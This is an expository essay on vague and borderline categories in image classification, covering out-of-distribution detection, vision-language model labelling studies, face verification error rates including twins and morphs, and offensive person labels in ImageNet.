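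ImageNet's crowd workers mistook every photograph in Fi-ImageNet-1k for an example of a known category, so the set consists largely of lookalikes. More than half show a close relative of the category in the original label, such as another breed of the same animal. The 65.0% therefore does not mean that detectors miss most objects outside the known categories in ordinary use.

Vision-language models, which match images to descriptions, allow a different approach. Besides the names of the known categories, researchers give the model a list of names for things outside them. The score is then

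S = K / (K + U)

where K adds up exp(similarity / 0.01) over the known names, and U does the same over the added names. Suppose that a photograph of a doughnut has a similarity of 0.30 to "bagel" and 0.32 to "doughnut", and that no other name comes close. Then S = e³⁰ / (e³⁰ + e³²), or about 12%, and the detector will probably reject it. If nobody put "doughnut" on the list, S is nearly 100%.

The choice of added names therefore matters a lot. The table shows false-positive rates on Fi-ImageNet-1k for SigLIP2 and the average for all eight vision-language models that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested. SigLIP2 was the strongest of the eight.

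| Added names | SigLIP2 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| 5,000 WordNet entries unlike any known category | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| 500 likely outsiders suggested by a language model | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| About 20 near relatives of each known category, from a GPT model | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the outsiders | 6.0% | 13.8% |

Nobody could use the last row in practice, since it requires knowing in advance which outsiders will appear. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models represent the images well enough but lack the right vocabulary. This is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The correct list has only 522 names and the GPT list about 19,600, so a known image has many more chances to match a GPT name by accident.

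### Is "unknown" as vague as "known"?

An outsider is an object that belongs to none of the known categories. If it is unclear whether an object is a bagel, and it is clearly nothing else on the list, then it is also unclear whether it is an outsider. So "unknown" can be vague wherever a known category is vague. The half-baked bagel is an exception. It is clearly not an outsider, because it must be either dough or a bagel and both are on the list.

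The word "contains" is also vague. A photograph with an orange in the background counts as known, but there is no exact size at which a distant orange stops counting. NINCO's makers left out the images they could not decide about, so the seemingly exact error rates describe only the remaining images. Not all of the 980 photographs that Rozumnyi and colleagues set aside are borderline. Some were too degraded to judge, and others showed an object that the annotators could not identify from the evidence they had.

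Long and colleagues compare out-of-distribution detection to the paradox of the heap, because nobody can specify how different from the training data an image must be to count as out-of-distribution. They propose measuring the difference instead. They used CLIP, a vision-language model, to compute how far each test image was from the nearest ImageNet image in content and in style, and divided each scale into eight levels.

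Most of their examples of disputed outsiders are not vague. The African bush elephant is a kind of African elephant, and a photograph of an athlete in a T-shirt shows a T-shirt, which is an ImageNet category. Better labels would settle both cases. The measurement is useful for cases that do form a continuum, but the distances come from CLIP, and another model might order the same images differently.

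Detectors don't need a sharp boundary to recognise things far from it, just as a man of two metres is clearly tall even though "tall" has no exact threshold. The evidence largely supports this reply to the argument from vagueness. EVA-02 accepted only 1.2% of the iNaturalist plants. In Long and colleagues' experiment, most methods scored nearly 40 points higher in AUROC at the largest difference in content than at the smallest.

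Detectors can fail to reject images that people would easily see don't belong to any known category. When Bitterwolf and colleagues tested plain black, white and grey images, like those a broken or covered camera might produce, ConvNeXt accepted every one as a known object with the Mahalanobis method but rejected them all with the simple maximum softmax score.

Even the objects that are hardest to reject can be clearly distinct from the known categories. The vision transformer with the Mahalanobis method, the best combination on NINCO, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, mostly because it classified them as sea lions. A similar classifier trained on the categories of ImageNet-21K, which include "fur seal", named the animal correctly in 92% of the same photographs. The difference between the two animals was visible in the photographs, and the first classifier only lacked a category for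 fur seals.

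## Whether vision-language models settle unclear categories

Vision-language models have no fixed list of categories, unlike the classifier that mistook fur seals for sea lions. A user can add "fur seal" by typing it, or ask the model to name the animal without supplying a list of labels. A half-baked bagel is a different problem, because people have a word for it but may still disagree about the label.

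Vision-language models classify photographs in one of two ways. Matching models, such as CLIP and SigLIP, compare a photograph with a written description of each category. Chat models that accept images, such as GPT-4o, write an answer, which researchers then match to a category.

### Two kinds of crane

CLIP turns a photograph into a list of numbers, v, and a description into another list of the same length, t. In training, the lists for a picture and its own caption become similar. To classify a photograph, the program computes its similarity to each category's description and chooses the highest:

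similarity = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

The simplest description is the bare name of the category. *CHiLS* (2023) explains that CLIP does much better if the name follows a phrase such as "A photo of a", because CLIP learned from captions.

That phrase does not help with "crane". ImageNet uses this name for two categories, the bird and the machine, so both have the same t and any photograph is equally similar to both. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, uses the two cranes to illustrate the problem. *ReCo* (2022) avoided it by dropping the categories with duplicate names, which left 996. A better remedy is to write descriptions that make the sense clear. *Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (2023) reports that this raised accuracy from 46% to 78% for the bird and from 0% to 76% for the machine. The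 machine presumably started at 0% because the program settled every tie in favour of the bird.

"Crane" is ambiguous in the same way as "bat", but other names were misleading in less obvious ways. In their 2024 study of ImageNet's flaws, Kisel and colleagues compared ImageNet's names with a set written by OpenAI, then improved on OpenAI's names by trial and error. The table shows how changing the names affected the accuracy of OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP.

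| Earlier name | New name | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| sorrel | common sorrel horse | 0% | 98% |
| notebook, notebook computer | notebook computer | 16% | 66% |
| canoe | kayak | 48% | 100% |
| coffeemaker | coffeepot | 48% | 84% |
| espresso machine | (unchanged) | 50% | 72% |

The model and the photographs stayed the same when the categories were renamed. "Sorrel" is a plant as well as a colour of horse, so the longer name removed an ambiguity. "Kayak" corrected an error, since all the validation photographs in that category show kayaks. Accuracy for espresso machines rose because the model assigned fewer of their photographs to a rival category, "coffeepot", after that category was renamed.

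The improvement for "notebook" is less meaningful. Since "notebook" and "laptop" are interchangeable, OpenCLIP cannot have become better at telling them apart. It probably predicted "notebook" more often. A score can therefore rise because the model's output more often matches whichever of two equally good words the dataset uses.

### Matching a written answer to a category

The team at the Czech Technical University in Prague that relabelled ImageNet also tested five chat models. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used the 31,250 ImageNet validation photographs from 625 categories, leaving out most wild animals because only an expert can label them reliably.

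The team's prompts for labels either offered four options, listed all 1,000 category names, or let the model answer freely. For free answers, a program converted the answer and each category name into lists of numbers, then chose the name whose list was closest to the answer's.

GPT-4o's agreement with the original labels depended heavily on the answer options it was given. On a sample of 625 photographs, it matched the original label 99.6% of the time when the three wrong options were random, 90.7% when they were categories that another classifier often confused with the right one, and 74.7% when the prompt listed all 1,000 category names. The 99.6% figure mostly shows that the random options were easy to rule out.

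Chat models told to choose a name from a list sometimes gave one that was not on it. One answered "camera lens" for a photograph labelled "lens cap", and ImageNet has no category for lenses. GPT-4o gave such answers for 5.3% of all photographs and 16.4% of those that fit no ImageNet category. An off-list answer is therefore some evidence that the list lacks the right name, but GPT-4o still chose a listed name for most of the photographs that fit no category.

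Earlier researchers had counted every answer outside the list of categories as wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead replaced each one with the nearest name on the list. For images that fit a listed category, this made 334 of GPT-4o's 1,427 off-list answers correct. The replacement is fairer when the model has used a synonym, but it discards any detail that the category names can't express, such as "toy" in "toy revolver" when the list has only "revolver".

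GPT-4o's answers also depended on which photographs were sent together. The team sent ten at a time. The model's accuracy on the original labels was 75.8% when the photographs were mixed and 86.0% when all ten came from the same category, because it tended to repeat one label for the whole group.

### Why relabelling helped chat models most

The corrected labels from Volkov and colleagues raised the measured accuracy of chat models by 5 to 6 points, far more than that of models trained on ImageNet. The last two columns of the table split the photographs with a single new label by whether the annotators kept or replaced the original label.

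| Model | Original labels | New labels | Label kept | Label replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (chat) | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL (chat) | 71.0% | 77.0% | 78.9% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 4 (chat) | 69.5% | 74.9% | 77.2% | 45.9% |
| SigLIP2 (matching) | 85.8% | 88.4% | 93.6% | 43.0% |
| EfficientNetV2 (trained on ImageNet) | 87.1% | 88.2% | 93.8% | 36.7% |
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet) | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |

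EVA-02 was the best model on images whose original label was right and the worst of these six on images whose original label was wrong. This is probably because ImageNet's training labels contain the same kinds of mistake as its validation labels, so a model trained on them learns to repeat those mistakes.

In the 625 categories, annotators rejected the original labels of 2,972 of the 31,250 photographs and assigned others from the list. EVA-02's answers matched the original label for 90.13% of all the photographs, and matched both the original and the new labels for 84.37%. The difference of 5.76% means that EVA-02 gave the rejected label for 1,800 photographs, or 61% of the 2,972. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 1,128 photographs, or 38%.

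Chat models also gained on photographs of several objects, because they had not learned which one ImageNet's builders had searched for.

The gain looks larger in the study of 625 categories, at 6.0 to 10.8 points, partly because Kisel and colleagues counted every answer as correct for the 1,345 photographs that show no ImageNet category. This rule can add as much as 4.3 points. Volkov and colleagues left such photographs out, so their 5 to 6 points are a better estimate. In both studies, the gains come mainly from correcting wrong and incomplete labels. They show that chat models are more accurate than the old labels indicated, but they provide little evidence about how these models handle borderline cases.

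The advantage of learning from language is clearer when a model has to read. Volkov and colleagues marked objects that people could identify only by reading text in the picture. On the 284 single-label photographs of this kind, GPT-5.4 scored 9.5 points higher than on single-label photographs in general, Gemma 4 scored 12.8 points higher, and Qwen3-VL scored 15.6 points higher. The three SigLIP models scored 6 to 7 points higher, while EfficientNetV2 scored 6.7 points lower. But EVA-02 also scored 3.9 points higher, and its score of 95.4% was above that of every chat model.

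Text can supply a fact that the object's appearance does not. A printed label can show whether the liquid in a bottle is water or gin, but only to a model that can read. If somebody has refilled the bottle with something else, a model that reads the label will be wrong, and so will a person looking at the same photograph.

### GPT-4o against trained annotators

Kisel and colleagues then checked whether a chat model could correct their annotators. Annotators re-examined the 2,972 photographs whose original label had been rejected in the first review. For each photograph, the reviewer saw the original label, the new label and the answers of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, in random order and with their sources hidden.

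GPT-4o gave a valid answer that conflicted with the new labels for about half of these photographs, or roughly 1,520. In 52.6% of the single-label cases and 49.5% of the multi-label cases, the reviewers accepted GPT-4o's answer as the only correct one or added it to the existing labels. The first annotators' label was completely wrong in 50.6% of the single-label cases.

This is good evidence that trained people overlook things and that a chat model can help find them. It doesn't show that GPT-4o labels photographs as well as trained annotators do, because the disputed photographs make up less than 5% of the 31,250 and the team chose them for their difficulty. The team also had no comparison group of reviewers who looked again without seeing GPT-4o's answer, and some of them would presumably have found the same mistakes. Hiding the source stopped reviewers from deferring to an answer because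 it came from a machine, but a plausible suggestion can still influence someone who is unsure.

A second look at an image is useful when the first annotator missed an object or confused two species. But it is unclear whether a half-baked bagel counts as a bagel, so GPT-4o's answer would be only one more opinion, and a reviewer who accepted it would not be correcting a mistake.

An expert had relabelled four categories of weasel-like animals, which gave the team a better standard for these. On 159 photographs from these categories, GPT-4o's accuracy was 64.2% by the original labels and 84.3% by the expert's. It recognised all 65 domestic ferrets but only 5 of the 28 European polecats. Domestic ferrets descend from polecats, the two can interbreed, and people often tell them apart by the surroundings. SigLIP 2's largest version recognised 22 of the 28 polecats, so the photographs did contain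 useful clues, either in the animal or in the background. A hybrid might be a true borderline case, because even knowing its full ancestry might not settle what to call it.

### Questions without an answer in the picture

A chat model can give answers that a fixed list does not allow. Its answer can treat "laptop" and "notebook" as synonyms, name both the cat and the dog, or call something a toy gun. If someone asks whether the stone lion at the safari lodge counts as a lion, it can reply with a question about how the answer will be used. It could describe Waismann's gigantic cat as "a cat-like animal the size of a house" without classifying it as a cat or ruling that out.

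Better wording cannot supply a missing fact, however, so a good model should sometimes decline to answer. *Dr. No* (2026) describes two tests of this. UNK-VQA changes a question or picture so that they no longer match, for example by replacing a noun, and includes "Unanswerable" among the options. MM-UPD pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version, such as by removing the correct option. Its strictest measure, dual accuracy, gives credit only if the model answers the solvable question correctly and declines the unsolvable one. A model that answered 90% of the solvable questions correctly and declined 60% of the unsolvable ones would have a dual accuracy between 50% and 60%.

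Such tests can be easier than they look. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark that made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A simple program could spot these questions with over 99% accuracy from the picture alone. *VisionTrap* (2025) makes a similar complaint about artificially degraded photographs. *From Knowing to Abstaining* therefore introduces a benchmark of unedited photographs that lack the evidence needed to answer the questions. It also objects that earlier tests prompt the model to judge whether a question has an answer, which an ordinary user would not do.

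"I can't tell from this picture" is the right answer for the glass of clear liquid. For the half-baked bagel it would be misleading, because it implies that a better picture would help. A better answer is that the object is partway between dough and bagel, but a test that offers only the category names and "Unanswerable" doesn't allow that answer.

### Vague words and shapes without names

In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) tested models on vague quantity words. They collected 1,089 photographs, each showing between 2 and 100 objects of one kind, and paired each with statements such as "There are many apples in the image", using "few", "a few", "some", "many" or "a lot of". With a slider, 203 participants gave 20,300 ratings of how accurate the statements were. As the number of objects rose, people's ratings rose for "many" and "a lot of" and fell for "few" and "a few".

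The researchers then tested five models in up to three ways. They calculated how likely each model was to produce each statement, asked it to rate the statements from 0 to 100, and asked it to choose the best one. LLaVA-OneVision's calculated likelihoods followed the human pattern fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52 for "many". When it had to choose the best statement, the correlation was 0.35. For Molmo, the correlations were −0.17 and 0.28, so it followed human judgments only when it was given all the options.

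Most of the models' ratings of statements were at or near the ends of the scale. This is not necessarily a mistake, since in Égré's model of "tall" a speaker also gives a definite yes or no on any one occasion. But a user who sees a rating of 0 or 100 can't tell that the case is borderline.

The models that Wong and colleagues tested were small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not apply to the best current models. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern with colours. Models agreed well with people on typical examples of a colour but much less on others. They could also give the same colour different names on different objects.

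Unforeseen objects raise another difficulty because they may have no name. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, showed models a shape and asked which of four shapes in a second picture matched it. Some shapes were familiar, such as stars and circles, and others were random squiggles. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Qwen3-VL, 8-billion-parameter version | Familiar shapes | Squiggles |
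|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 99.7% | 57.1% |
| Answer after reasoning in words | 99.9% | 37.7% |
| Comparison of the model's internal features | 100% | 86.1% |

In the last row, the researchers bypassed the written answer and compared the numbers the model had computed for each shape. Those numbers usually contained enough information to find the match. Reasoning in words made the model worse at matching squiggles, apparently because it generated inaccurate descriptions and relied on them.

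Teaching the models arbitrary names for the squiggles closed much of the gap, and training them directly on the matching task worked even better. So the weakness seems to come from how companies usually train these models, and further training can correct it. These puzzles tested perception, since each had a right answer, but people could still disagree about whether a squiggle slightly different from a named one should have the same name.

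### Rewording the question

A model should give the same answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested three models on eight wordings of a question about an object's colour, such as "What color is this car?" and "Identify the color of the car", with 100 samples per model. On average, all eight answers agreed in 81.7% of cases. *PARC* (2025) found that models handled rewording better than changes that altered the correct answer.

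Rewording questions about medical images can change many of a model's answers without changing its accuracy, if about as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording changed between 8% and 23% of the answers that four systems gave about pathology slides, but had no measurable effect on their accuracy. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini changed 19.3% of its answers on 500 difficult medical questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 22.8%. Those rates are probably higher than usual, because the researchers chose questions on which models often changed their answers.

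Consistency is not enough either, because a model can give consistent answers while hardly using the image. SlideChat, the pathology system whose answers changed least when the wording changed, was about as accurate when the researchers removed the slide or substituted a different one.

People are inconsistent too, as the experiment on whether elevators are vehicles showed. A model that calls a borderline object a "vehicle" under one wording and "not a vehicle" under another may resemble a human speaker. But if its answer about whether a tumour is present changes with the wording, one of the answers is wrong. A changed answer is therefore a reason to look more closely at a case, but someone still has to find out whether the category is vague or the model is unreliable.

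### The spread of human and model answers

Stray clicks could explain many of the human disagreements that Singh and Pakrashi found on tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. Their second dataset is stronger evidence that people really disagree. It consists of small greyscale pictures of faces, each with up to ten votes for an expression such as sadness, fear or contempt. People were unanimous on 28.0% of the 3,572 test pictures, while the same eight kinds of ordinary classifier were unanimous on 56.3%. If people clicked the wrong button 2% of the time, ten of them would still agree on about 82% of the pictures (0.98¹⁰), so most of the human disagreement must be real. Some of it may come from the poor resolution, and some from expressions that lie between two categories.

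The models had learned from the majority vote for each picture, so their training labels did not show where people disagreed. Vision-language models learn from far more varied text, but their answers may still not vary as people's do. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) compared two families of chat models with the full range of human votes on questions that divided people, including whether content was political. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model came closest to the human votes in four of six comparisons. In the Gemma-3 family, a medium-sized model equalled or beat the largest in five of six.

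People's answers may also differ only in wording. *DLWM* (2026) examined a standard set of questions about photographs, each with ten human answers, and found that fewer than seven of the ten matched the most common answer for 18.6% of the questions. It warns that this figure includes subjective questions and different phrasings of the same answer, so it doesn't measure the share of ambiguous pictures.

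Chat models also tend to choose a single interpretation when a task calls for several. Kommers, Mihai and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models*, used the game Dixit, in which a player gives a clue to a picture and succeeds only if some, but not all, of the other players identify it. For a card showing a woman in wintry surroundings, a human player offered "Let it go", and three of four players found the card. GLM-4.6V wrote "A woman in a long blue cloak", which fitted only that card. Across 4,200 clues, the six models tested were consistently too specific. Telling the models to consider how other players would interpret the clue reduced the problem but did not remove it.

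Better training might bring the distribution of model answers closer to that of human answers. If 60% of informed people call something a bagel and 40% call it dough, a model that predicts this split is right about how people use the words. But the split is no reason to treat the minority as mistaken, and a user who needs a single label must still choose one based on what the label is for.

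## Face verification: are these two photographs of the same person?

Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A phone does this when its owner unlocks it by looking at the screen, and an automatic border gate does it when it compares a traveller with a passport photograph. People may disagree about a pair of photographs, as they do about a half-baked bagel, but here one side is right, because the photographs show either the same person or two different people.

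### From two photographs to a yes or no

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes the steps. It was written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software. The program finds and aligns the face in each photograph. A neural network then turns each face into a vector, a list of numbers also called an embedding or template. Developers train the network on photographs of many people until pictures of the same person get similar vectors and pictures of different people get dissimilar ones. The network does not sort faces into a fixed list of people, so it can compare faces that were not in its training data. The program then computes a similarity score from the two vectors and answers "same person" if the score reaches a threshold.

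Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose that the passport photograph gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the photograph from the gate gives (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both vectors have length 1, so their similarity, by the formula that CLIP also uses, is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96

A stranger whose photograph gives (0, 0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48. With a threshold of 0.7, the gate opens for the first traveller but not for the stranger.

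Scores from different programs are not comparable. Grother reports the scores four programs gave two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 program returned 6,803.72 and a 2025 program 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers score that high. A 2014 program returned 0.562 and failed to match the photographs, since about one pair of strangers in 500 scores as high on that program. A score therefore means little until someone has measured how often pairs of strangers score as high. That measurement does not determine the threshold for a match, which Grother says the system's owner chooses "to implement a policy".

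### Two error rates

The false non-match rate (FNMR) concerns genuine pairs, which show the same person. The false match rate (FMR) concerns impostor pairs, which show different people. If T is the threshold, then

FNMR = genuine pairs scoring below T / all genuine pairs

FMR = impostor pairs scoring T or above / all impostor pairs

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate (FMR) and raises the false non-match rate (FNMR). The number of errors at a border checkpoint also depends on how many travellers are impostors, which neither rate measures.

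Suppose that one million people use a border's gates and some of them carry a stranger's passport. The table's error rates for the strict threshold are the best that NIST reported in late 2026 for comparing visa photographs with border photographs. The error rates for the lax threshold and the numbers of impostors are invented.

| Threshold | Impostors | Genuine travellers refused | Impostors let through, on average | Impostors among those refused |
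|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (FMR 1 in 1,000,000, FNMR 0.14%) | 100 | 1,400 | 0.0001 | 6.7% |
| Strict | 10,000 | 1,386 | 0.01 | 87.8% |
| Lax (FMR 1 in 1,000, FNMR 0.05%) | 100 | 500 | 0.1 | 16.7% |
| Lax | 10,000 | 495 | 10 | 95.3% |

With the strict threshold and 100 impostors, about 14 in 15 of the people the gates refuse are who they claim to be, even though the program is right more than 99.8% of the time. With 10,000 impostors, nearly nine in ten of the people refused are impostors. A guard who treated every refusal as evidence of fraud would usually be wrong at the first border but right at the second, although both use the same software.

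The lax threshold spares about 900 genuine travellers in either case. Whether that is worth letting in ten impostors out of 10,000 depends on what the impostors might do. The impostors in this example carry the passports of random strangers, but someone who borrowed a lookalike's would have a much better chance of getting through.

### Where the right answer comes from

The choice of threshold affects whether the gate opens, but the identity of the person standing there doesn't depend on it. By contrast, a park authority can decide whether a roller skate counts as a vehicle in that park.

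NIST scores verification programs against records of who was in each photograph, such as those kept with mugshots, rather than people's opinions of whether two faces look alike. It can therefore detect if a program outperforms every human judge, which would not be possible for a classifier scored against ImageNet's labels.

The records can also reveal bad habits in human experts. Biometric Update's *NIST finds forensic face specialists favor ears but overlook foreheads* describes a study of 27 specialists from US federal agencies. They saw photographs of two people and had to identify which one appeared in a third photograph, with only some facial features visible. Specialists who could choose which feature to reveal favoured the ears and seldom picked the forehead. Yet when they saw only one feature, the estimated probability of a correct answer was 93% for ears and 94% for foreheads. The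 forehead figure is less certain because it rests on fewer trials, but more trials could settle whether the specialists are neglecting a useful feature. No such study could show that bakers look at the wrong part of a half-baked bagel, because there is no record of what it really was at that moment.

### NIST's results from late 2026

Developers submit their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. According to *Face Technology Evaluations*, NIST split its old Face Recognition Vendor Test in two. One part tests whether programs can verify identity, and the other covers image analysis. The table shows the lowest false non-match rates after the updates of 6 October and 6 November 2026, from Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*.

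| Photographs compared | False match rate | Lowest false non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% |
| Visa application and border crossing | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% |
| Two border crossings | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% |
| Self-service kiosk and border crossing | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.72% |

The last three rows use the same false match rate, so they show how much the photographs matter. Visa photographs are high quality, while kiosk photographs vary in lighting and the traveller may not face the camera. The best program for kiosk photographs made about 27 times as many errors as the best program for visa photographs. At the border with 100 impostors, a program with the kiosk error rate would turn away about 37,000 genuine travellers instead of 1,400.

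It is less certain that the kiosk photographs themselves are to blame. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) listed one program with a kiosk rate of only 0.53% in NIST's results of 1 September. The later article leaves that program out without explaining why.

Ordinary programs do considerably worse than the best ones. About three in ten programs with results on visa and border photographs miss a target of 2.5%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.

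### Ageing, poor photographs and unequal error rates

Two photographs of a woman at 20 and at 70 show the same person even if they look very different. Ageing therefore weakens the evidence but doesn't make the case borderline. Grother lists long-term ageing among the remaining causes of error, along with very poor photographs, children's faces and injuries. He says a search for a face will succeed if the stored photograph is no more than "X" years old and other conditions are met, but he doesn't give a value for X.

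The Lennon comparison suggests that newer programs handle ageing much better than those of 2014. In another informal test, Grother added his 2004 portrait to photographs of 12 million other people, and programs could find it using a 2021 photograph of him. Two men's faces are weak evidence. NIST has a separate category for mugshots taken at least 12 years apart, as Biometric Update notes in its report on the March 2026 results, and the agency plans to add photographs with longer gaps to its tests of face searches.

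A bad photograph can cause a program to match two different people, as well as stop it from recognising someone. Grother shows that a face only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high score against a different person's, and that both error rates rise when people turn their heads. He recommends keeping such images away from the network. A border officer can do this by taking another photograph, which ImageNet's annotators could not do.

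The same threshold can also produce different error rates for different groups. Grother gives figures for men aged 20 to 35 from a program with a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000. The program falsely matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550. One overall rate would hide this difference, which makes the gate much easier for some impostors to fool than for others.

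### Wrong names in the records

The records that NIST relies on contain label errors, including photographs of two people filed under one name. Suppose that a program wrongly rejects 0.1% of genuine pairs, and that 0.2% of the pairs labeled as genuine actually show two people. If the program correctly answers "different" for those mislabeled pairs, the test counts those answers as errors, and the measured false non-match rate is about 0.3%. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports that false non-match rates were substantially lower on a new set of mugshots with more reliable identity labels.

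In other labeling errors, one person is filed under two names, so a correct match counts as a false one. If an algorithm's false match rate is one in a million, one such pair per million comparisons is enough to double the measured rate. Grother names this as one cause of high similarity scores between supposedly different people in a search of 12 million mugshots. Algorithms from sixteen developers now have false non-match rates of 0.20% or 0.21% on NIST's mugshots, and wrong labels may account for some of the remaining errors.

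Anyone who traced the paperwork or compared fingerprints could correct these labels. Each label names a particular person, so no one has to decide what it covers, as they would with ImageNet's "canoe".

### Identical twins

Identical twins are a harder test because a photograph may contain too little evidence to tell them apart. Before modern networks, Paone, Bowyer and colleagues (2014) found that all seven programs they tested performed significantly worse on identical twins than on other people. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested programs on twins again for NIST, using 5,938 photographs of 698 pairs, many from an annual twins festival. The table gives the range for five programs that did well on ordinary mugshots.

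| People compared | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mugshots of two people of the same sex | 0.01% |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 2.9% to 16.2% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78.3% to 84.8% |
| Identical twins | 99.5% to 99.6% |

The few identical twins whom the programs told apart had different face shapes or wore hats. Identical twins score about as high as two mugshots of one person, so a threshold high enough to separate the twins would also reject many pairs that do show one person. Programs also had not improved on same-sex twins as they had on ordinary faces.

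The festival photographs probably exaggerate the problem a little. Each comparison used photographs taken on the same day, whereas a twin using a borrowed passport might have to match a picture taken years earlier. But same-sex twins also scored above the threshold in poorer photographs from immigration checks. By Grother's figures, about 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins, so these failures affect more people than would be expected from a false match rate of one in a million.

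Identical twins are still clearly two people, not a borderline case of one person. Biometric Update's *FBI twin research highlights why multimodal biometrics still matter* notes that they have different fingerprints and irises. The article also describes how border officials in Romania questioned a British traveller about a trip to Amsterdam that her identical twin had made. The officials were unsure which sister had gone, but the question had a definite answer, which the sisters knew.

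The face itself may contain enough evidence to tell twins apart. Hanaoka and colleagues mention a patented method from 2004 that could do so by skin texture. They note that many current networks shrink or compress photographs, which removes such detail. NIST still reported false matches between twins in its update of 6 November 2026, according to Business News This Week's *Can Identical Twins Bypass Smartphone Face Recognition*.

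### Morphs

A morph is a single photograph that blends the faces of two or more people. If a passport office accepts one, more than one of those people may be able to travel on the same passport. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, explain that a border guard will see a resemblance to either traveller and that a face recognition program will give either a score high enough to count as a match, which NIST describes as "falsely identifying the image as belonging to both original individuals".

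It is debatable whether "both" is the wrong answer. Each person contributed to the morph, so "neither" seems no better, and naming only one of them would be arbitrary. Someone who knew which photographs went into the morph could still hesitate over whether it was a photograph of the first person. If her share were 99%, most people would probably call it a retouched photograph of her, and there is no exact share at which it would stop being one. The vagueness is in the phrase "photograph of", since the two people remain distinct and only one of them is standing at the gate.

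NIST's *FATE MORPH* describes one of the newer tests in the agency's evaluation, "demorphing," in which programs try to recover pictures of the two original people from a blended photograph.

A passport office can avoid the puzzle because it needs a photograph of the applicant alone. It only has to determine whether the picture is a morph, and that question has a factual answer even if the picture doesn't reveal it. Ngan and Grother distinguish two kinds of detector. A single-image detector looks for traces of blending, and often does very poorly on types of morph missing from its training data. A differential detector also uses a trusted photograph, such as one taken at a border gate, and its accuracy varies less between types of morph.

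In May 2026, Mei Ngan of NIST said that a leading differential detector would catch about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Nobody knows how common morphs are. If 100 of a million passport photographs were morphs, the detector would catch 72 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. Ngan and Grother suggest that an agency choose its threshold partly by how many alarms its staff can investigate, and add that trusted photography would reduce the threat significantly.

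Ngan also showed that, over seven years, five leading developers' recognition programs came to make far fewer misses but got little or no better at resisting morphs. NIST hopes that if developers solve the problem of twins, they may also solve the problem of morphs. This seems plausible, since both require a program to detect small differences between very similar faces.

### Categories without a hidden fact

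Nobody can write down a rule for telling whether two photographs show the same person, but programs have learned to tell with very few errors when the photographs are good. This is strong evidence that a machine can learn a distinction that people cannot define, which is encouraging for other categories that are hard to define, such as "bagel".

A false non-match rate of 0.14% means that the program wrongly rejected about 14 in 10,000 pairs of photographs of the same person, regardless of what anyone thought of the faces. But if a program labelled half-baked bagels, researchers could measure at most how closely its answers matched those of informed people. Success at verification therefore can't show that a program would be right about borderline cases, or even that such cases have right answers.

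The success is also in identifying whose face is in a photograph, which is a different task from deciding whether something is a face at all. When an electrical socket looks like a face, there is no person whose records could settle whether it counts as one. Anyone who draws conclusions about learned values from learned faces needs to specify which of these two abilities the comparison relies on.

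## Offensive and judgmental labels for people in ImageNet

ImageNet's builders sorted photographs of people into categories. The 1,000 categories that most researchers use include only three for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But the full collection, which reached 21,841 categories in 2011, had 2,832 for people. Some were harmless, such as "skier" and "cashier". Others included "debtor", "snob", "failure" and many racist and sexist slurs.

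### How dictionary entries became labels

ImageNet took these labels from WordNet, which psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began compiling in 1985. A dictionary has good reason to include slurs, since readers may need to find out what one means and that it is offensive. But labeling a photograph with a slur applies it to the person pictured, while a dictionary entry isn't about anyone in particular.

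ImageNet's builders tried to keep out offensive labels by removing entries whose definitions carried a warning such as "derogatory" or "slur". Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), a team that included two of the original builders, report in *Towards Fairer Datasets* that some offensive words got past this filter.

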